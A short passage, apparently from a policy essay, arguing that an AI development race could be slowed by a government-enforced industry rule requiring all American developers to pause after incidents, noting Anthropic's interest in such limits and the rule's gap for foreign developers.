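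A race could also be eased without a single owner. Anthropic distinguishes between one company choosing to put safety ahead of speed and a whole industry agreeing on its pace, and it wants a lawful, verifiable way to reach such an agreement as soon as possible. It has an obvious interest in limits that would also bind its rivals. But a rule that made every American developer pause after an incident like those of July would protect careful companies, as shared safety rules protect careful airlines. The government would have to enforce the rule, and because it would not own the companies, it would avoid DOE's conflict of interest. The rule would still not cover foreign developers.
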